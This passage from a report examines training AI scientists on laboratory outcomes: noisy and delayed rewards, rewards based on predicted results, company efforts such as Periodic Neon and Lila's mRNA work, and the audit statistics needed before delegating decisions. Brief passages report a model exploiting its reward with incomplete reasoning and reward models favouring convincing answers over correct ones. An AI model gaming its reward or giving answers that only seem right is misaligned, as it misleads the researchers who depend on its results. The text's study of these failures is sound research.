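Here *r* is the reward for one attempt, and *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The software makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For a proof, the reward can be 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. For a protein mixture, it can be the measured grams of protein per dollar.

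The calculation is the same in both cases, but the model usually learns less from a laboratory result. Zitnik and co-authors describe feedback from biomedical tests as "sparse, delayed, and noisy".

Suppose 1% of a system's hypotheses are true and it tests them in groups of eight. Even with a perfect test, all eight fail in 92% of groups. Every attempt in such a group has the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that group. A mathematics system can try hundreds more proofs at little expense, but a laboratory would have to run hundreds more experiments.

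The wait for laboratory results limits how often the model can improve. A short training run of 16 updates would take at least 13 days if each update waited for a 20-hour incubation, and at least 16 years if each waited for a one-year clinical trial.

Because of noise, training sometimes rewards the wrong attempt. Identical wells in GPT-5's protein experiments typically varied by 17%. If one mixture is really 10% better than another and each fills four wells, the worse one will score higher about 20% of the time. With 16 wells each, this falls to about 5%, at four times the cost. Random errors slow learning but tend to cancel out over many updates. An assay that gives some compounds falsely good results is more harmful, because the model learns to propose more of those compounds.

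A single reward for a whole experiment gives little information about which part of the attempt was good, because the reward is the same whether the experiment failed because of the hypothesis, the protocol or a bad reagent. *SCI-PRM* (2026) describes a second AI model that scores each step of the reasoning. On a set of multi-step problems about protein function, training with these scores gave a gain of 14.39% over rewarding only the final answer. But unlike experimental results, step scores from an AI model are not independent evidence, and in the Ginkgo project an AI judge's scores had no clear relation to which designs worked.

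A correct answer can also come from poor reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better, which random guessing gets right half the time. In early runs, the model exploited the reward and produced incomplete reasoning, so the researchers had to train it on examples of reasoning before using the reward.

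Sometimes the outcome hardly depends on the action. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) uses archived recordings to study how an electrical pulse changes the behaviour of xenobots, small moving clusters of frog cells. Before using any language model, the researchers separate behaviours that the pulse affects from those that occur equally often without it. If xenobots turned left 60% of the time with or without a pulse, a model rewarded for left turns would be rewarded 60% of the time whichever pulse it chose.

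### Predicted results as a cheaper reward

One way to avoid the cost of running experiments is to base the model's reward on their predicted results. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does this for AI research, where scoring a single proposal properly means training a model. A second language model uses records of earlier experiments to predict each proposal's gain, and that prediction is the reward.

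Such predictions do contain information. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected over 2,600 records of real AI experiments, which used more than 171,000 hours on H100 processors, or about 66 hours per record. Knowledge drawn from these records raised the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true rankings of new interventions by 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

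The same approach has worked in biology. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* describes rBio, a language model trained on the predictions of a "virtual cell", software that predicts how cells behave. On questions about switching genes on or off, rBio matched a version trained directly on experimental data. This is encouraging because software can produce predictions much faster than a laboratory can produce results. The virtual cell's predictions still have to be accurate, which only experiments can establish.

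In materials science, a material that passes computational tests may still be impractical to make. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* asks language models to find new insulating materials that conduct heat well, for use in computer chips. Seven models found between 1.3 and 4.0 materials per run that passed the computational tests, but only one material, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible synthesis route. Under a training reward based on those tests, all of them would have counted as successes.

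The predictor's mistakes can also build up. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* periodically adds predicted gains to its data as if they were outcomes. If the predictor overrates one kind of proposal, training will produce more proposals of that kind, and the error will persist until someone runs the real experiment.

### Companies that train on their own experiments

#### Periodic Labs

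Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, founded Periodic Labs with the materials researcher Ekin Dogus Cubuk. The company aims to create an AI scientist, according to its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025). It wants its own laboratories partly because they produce negative results, which scientists seldom publish.

Fedus gives further reasons in an interview reported in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus* (2026). Two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions, and papers often leave out important details. Old data are of little use without a record of what the experimenters were trying to do. He chose to work on materials because experiments there are fairly quick, the signal is reasonably clear and good simulators already exist.

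*Investing in Periodic Labs*, by the investor a16z, goes further and says that when you predict a material's properties and then make it, "you know definitively whether you were right". The A-Lab dispute is a counterexample. A-Lab's researchers had the powders and the X-ray patterns, but it still took more than two years to correct the claims about what they had made.

The main published result, from September 2026, concerns this problem of interpretation. Periodic Neon is a model of about one trillion parameters that reads X-ray diffraction patterns and was trained partly on data from the company's laboratory. According to 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Neon solved 55.3% of 134 problems that the company had chosen because experts find them hard. It beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1; Fable solved about 40%. Neon cost a little over $4 per problem, compared with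 over $7 for Astra.

Neon also led on 198 problems from chemical systems that the company had removed from its training data, though the company says these were easier. This is good evidence that Neon can read patterns from unfamiliar chemistry. It doesn't show how much the laboratory data contributed, because the company compared Neon with other companies' models and not with Neon before it was trained on that data. Software also matters a lot. Periodic's own set of tools gave 3.8 times the success rate of a setup based on Claude Code with standard X-ray tools, at a similar cost per problem.

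#### Lila Sciences

Lila Sciences has a broader aim. *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (Beam, 2026), by the company's chief technology officer, argues that AI has nearly used up the text on the internet and that experiments can be the next source of training data. The company's *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* describes a network of laboratories "providing real-world training rewards" across fields from DNA to catalysts.

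Beam reports that Lila has produced trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text or data that language models process. That total is a poor measure of how much the company has learned from nature, because it includes text in which the model reasons about science, and because testing a messenger RNA (mRNA) of 2,000 letters may give only one useful measurement.

Lila Sciences' *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026) reports that the company has designed, made and tested over 950,000 mRNA sequences in cells and fed the results back into its model. One sequence, for a protein that stimulates red blood cell production, made as much protein on day 15 as a benchmark sequence did on day 2. Lila's designs for five other proteins also lasted longer in human cells than published sequences.

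Three of Lila's scientists then used the approach to design an mRNA treatment that makes immune cells attack B cells, another type of immune cell, and reached tests in non-human primates in under six months. B cells fell to almost zero by day 4. According to the announcement's text, this lasted through day 14, but according to the description of its graph, B cells were at 45% of their original level by then. With the benchmark treatment they were at 146%, so Lila's treatment still did much better.

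These results show that Lila can find durable mRNA. They do not show how much of that success came from what the model learned and how much came from testing a huge number of sequences and keeping the best. To measure the learning, Lila could choose a protein that is absent from the training data and have two versions of the model each design 100 sequences for it. Only one version would have been trained on the 950,000 results. The laboratory would test all 200 sequences.

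No group appears to have published both the number of experiments used to train a system on wet-lab outcomes and the system's scores on unseen problems before and after that training. In July 2026, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, which names both Lila and Periodic, pointed to a gap between what such companies claim and the evidence they have released, a gap that Neon has since narrowed somewhat.

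### Are 150,000 data points enough?

Smith and colleagues write that the GPT-5 and Ginkgo project generated data "at a scale sufficient to support reinforcement learning", with almost 150,000 data points in total. They do not report using the data for reinforcement learning. GPT-5 read the results and used them to design the next plates.

Most of the 150,000 are probably repeat readings, since 36,000 mixtures in four wells each would give 144,000. The number of separate attempts depends on the skill that the model is supposed to learn:

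| Skill | One attempt | Attempts in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a good mixture | A mixture | About 36,000 |
| Designing a useful plate | A plate | About 580 |
| Running a research campaign | The whole six months | 1 |

The claim is plausible for the first skill, because thousands of scored mixtures should be enough to train a model to propose better ones for this protein and this type of lysate. The project supplies only one example for the third skill.

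The reward would also need to be chosen carefully, because even with 150,000 readings a model can learn to optimise for the wrong container. Smith and colleagues list six top mixtures with nearly the same ingredient cost per litre. The two that made protein most cheaply in tubes had the lowest yields of the six in 384-well plates, so a reward based on those plates would have ranked them last. The tube ranking is itself uncertain, because the differences in tubes were small compared with the variation between replicates.

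A direct test would be to train a model on these results, then have it and the version without this training design mixtures for several other proteins. If the trained version needed fewer experiments, it would have learned something about cell-free synthesis in general from the data.

### How long a track record has to be

Before accepting an AI system's decisions without checking them, people need an estimate of how often it is wrong. Suppose its error rate is *e* and the laboratory checks *n* randomly chosen decisions. If the checks are independent, the probability of finding no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

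*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean checks, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The table shows what this costs at the two prices from the Eve study, its projection for robotic tests and its figure for manual replication:

| Clean checks | Error rate is below | Cost at $278 each | Cost at $52,574 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | $8,340 | $1.6 million |
| 300 | About 1% | $83,400 | $15.8 million |
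| 3,000 | About 0.1% | $834,000 | $158 million |

A company could easily justify spending $83,400 to qualify a system that will make thousands of decisions, but few would spend $15.8 million. A single error also increases the number of checks needed to show an error rate below 1%, to 473.

These figures assume that the check is always right. If each test has 80% power, about 60 of 300 true claims will fail, so even an AI scientist that made only true claims would appear to make many errors. The laboratory could retest each claim that fails, up to four tests per claim. True claims would then almost always pass, and the cost would rise by only about 25%. But a false claim would also get up to four chances to pass, and with a false positive rate of 5% per test, it would pass 19% of the time. With these retests, the clean record would show that the error rate is below about 1.2%.

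Whether a 1% error rate is low enough depends on how much a mistake would cost. If a wrong decision costs *H*, a check costs *c* and the error rate is *e*, a decision is worth checking when *eH* is greater than *c*. At a 1% error rate, a $278 check is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $27,800, and a $52,574 check is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $5.3 million. When checks are cheap, it is easy to run enough of them to justify skipping later ones, but skipping them also saves less money.

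#### When new decisions differ from the checked ones

The bound applies only to decisions like those in the sample. Suppose an AI system is wrong on 0.1% of routine compounds and 30% of unusual ones, and 1% of the checked compounds are unusual. Its average error rate is then 0.4%, and it has about a 30% chance of passing 300 checks without an error. If it passes, the laboratory would be correct to conclude that its error rate is below 1%. But if the laboratory then moves to a project where half of the compounds are unusual, the system will be wrong 15% of the time.

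The A-Lab's record has the same weakness, because the lab did far better with compositions similar to those chemists had already reported than with unfamiliar ones. A closed loop is likely to shift towards unfamiliar cases, because its purpose is to move away from what the laboratory has already tried.

A new version of the model also needs a new record, or at least a fresh sample. A record of 300 decisions may contain far fewer than 300 independent checks. If the compounds belong to ten chemical families, and the system is either right or wrong about a whole family, there are only ten. A record with no errors then shows only that the system is wrong about fewer than 26% of families.

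The best protection is to keep checking a random share of decisions after delegation begins, with the selection hidden from the AI system. If a laboratory checks 5% of decisions and the error rate rises to 10%, it will find the first error after about 200 decisions on average. That is fast enough for screening compounds but far too slow if each decision is a clinical trial.

### Which fields can supply enough checks

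The figures for cost and noise in this table come mostly from the projects in earlier sections, so they are examples more than averages.

| Field | Cost of a check | Delay | Noise | How close the test is to the real question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-free chemistry | $39 for a protein check at Ginkgo | 20 hours of incubation, or 5–10 days as an order | About 17% between identical wells | Close, if the protein and container are the same |
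| Materials synthesis | Few published figures | Hours to days | Precise signals that can be hard to interpret | Close for whether a material can be made, distant for whether it will last in a device |
| Cell biology | $278 per effect (projected, by robot) to about $17,000 (by hand) | Days to weeks | High, with frequent disagreement between laboratories | Cells in a dish stand in for a tissue or a patient |
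| Animal studies | Usually more than cell work | Weeks to three years | High, often with few animals | Animals stand in for people, sometimes badly |
| Clinical medicine | Usually millions of dollars per trial | Months to years | High, so trials need many patients | Very close, if the trial measures what patients care about |
| Field science | From a cheap sensor to an expedition | A season to decades | High, because sites and weather differ | The real system, often without a controlled comparison |

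Cell-free chemistry is the easiest field in which to train AI and delegate work to it, because a mistake wastes a few wells and is discovered the next day. Materials synthesis could be nearly as suitable if software could reliably consider rival explanations of an X-ray pattern. That is a reason to take Neon seriously, even though it discovers nothing by itself.

Automation could change cell biology the most, because checks by hand are so expensive there. But making a test on cells cheaper doesn't make it better at predicting what happens in patients. An AI system could build an excellent record of predicting what drugs do to a cell line and still have no record of predicting what they do to people. Animal studies, which cost more, have the same problem, as the failed ALS drugs show.

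In medicine, the test can be almost identical to the question, but there are too few tests. The United States approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, so even a record of every approval would take about six years to reach 300 decisions, and the AI system would have changed many times by then. A record can grow much faster for narrower decisions that occur thousands of times a year, such as reading a scan.

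Laboratory robots help field science least. Researchers have to wait for heavy rain to find out if a restored wetland reduces flooding, and they may have no comparable wetland to serve as a control. Cheap sensors can provide many more measurements of the restored wetland, but not a second wetland to compare it with.

### What an experiment can settle

Even within one field, some judgements are much easier to delegate than others. Take a project on a new drug:

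- *Does this compound bind to the protein?* An experiment can settle this, once people have agreed on the conditions and on how strong the binding has to be. Two different assays and good controls leave little to argue about.
- *Does the compound work by blocking that protein?* Experiments inform the answer. If cells without the protein stop responding to the drug, the explanation becomes more likely, but the drug might act on something else that needs the protein. The verdict depends on which rival explanations people have thought of.
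- *Is this disease the right one to work on?* No experiment can settle this. Data can show how many people have the disease and how likely a treatment is to work, but someone still has to weigh these patients against others and decide how much risk is acceptable.

Mistakes happen when people treat an answer to the first kind of question as an answer to the second. Li states this as the principle that "validation does not determine claim level".

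The practical approach is to split a decision into parts before delegating any of it. An AI system with a good record of predicting binding can decide which compounds go forward on the basis of binding. A person should probably still review the proposed mechanism, with an independent system listing rival explanations. People should still choose the disease, and can use the AI's forecasts of cost and success as evidence.

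Questions about mechanism are easier to check if researchers split them into parts they can measure, as the Chalmers group did with its yeast hypotheses. Someone still has to judge whether the parts together establish the original claim, and that judgement is harder to check than any of the parts.

### Does skill on checkable questions carry over?

The limits of experimental checking would matter much less if AI systems could learn good judgement from questions with quick answers and apply it to questions without them. It is reasonable to think they can, because working out whether a compound binds requires looking for confounders, considering other explanations for the data and avoiding overconfidence, all of which also help with questions about mechanism. A model rewarded for thousands of correct verdicts might learn these habits.

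Some evidence suggests that what AI systems learn in one setting can help in others. Biohub reports that after rBio learned which genes tend to be active together, it got better at a different task, answering questions about switching genes on or off. Wang and colleagues found that knowledge from experiments in one AI research setting could be reused in others. Neon did well on chemical systems that were not in its training data.

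The most direct test had less encouraging results. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) trained a small language model by reinforcement learning on simulated laboratory problems. In the replication tasks, the model receives a claimed treatment effect, data from the laboratory's own experiment, a quality-control log and a budget for new experiments. It analyses the data and commits to decisions, which software then checks. The study tested the model on 30 new replication tasks and on eight tasks that required comparing methods. It also trained a second version on a mixture of both kinds of task.

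| Training | Success on new replication tasks | Success on new method-comparison tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory problems only, 8 updates | 57.9% | 17.2% |
| Laboratory problems only, 16 updates | 72.1% | 12.5% |
| Mixture, 8 updates | 50.8% | 21.9% |
| Mixture, 16 updates | 58.3% | 32.8% |

Further training on laboratory problems helped with new problems of the same kind but apparently not with comparing methods. The success rate at comparing methods fell from 17.2% to 12.5%, but that is a drop from 11 successes to eight in 64 attempts, which could easily be chance. There was also only one training run of each type. Still, if general scientific judgement had improved much, both columns should have risen. Including method comparison in the training helped far more.

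Other evidence also suggests that skill at answering well-posed questions doesn't automatically transfer to running a research project. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* reports that models trained with reinforcement learning approached expert performance on graduate-level science questions, while agents completed only a small fraction of open-ended research tasks. Models have improved since July 2026, so the gap may be smaller now.

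Training can also teach a model to give answers that seem right, whether or not they are. Fedus says that the reward models behind ChatGPT, which learned from people's preferences between answers, mostly captured style and intent and were insensitive to correctness. People may also reward a convincing explanation when nobody can check a judgement about mechanism or importance. Rewards based on experimental results avoid this problem only for the questions the experiments cover.

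All of the positive results are limited to transfer between questions whose answers the researchers could check. There may be no way to measure transfer to a question with no agreed answer, such as which problem deserves the next ten years of work.

Questions that just take a long time to answer are more tractable. A laboratory could train one version of a model on quick experiments, keep another version without that training, and record both versions' predictions about which proposed mechanisms will survive the next five years of tests. If the trained version did clearly better, that would justify delegating more judgments about mechanisms to it. Until someone has such a result, a good record on binding assays is a reason to delegate binding assays, but not judgments about mechanisms.
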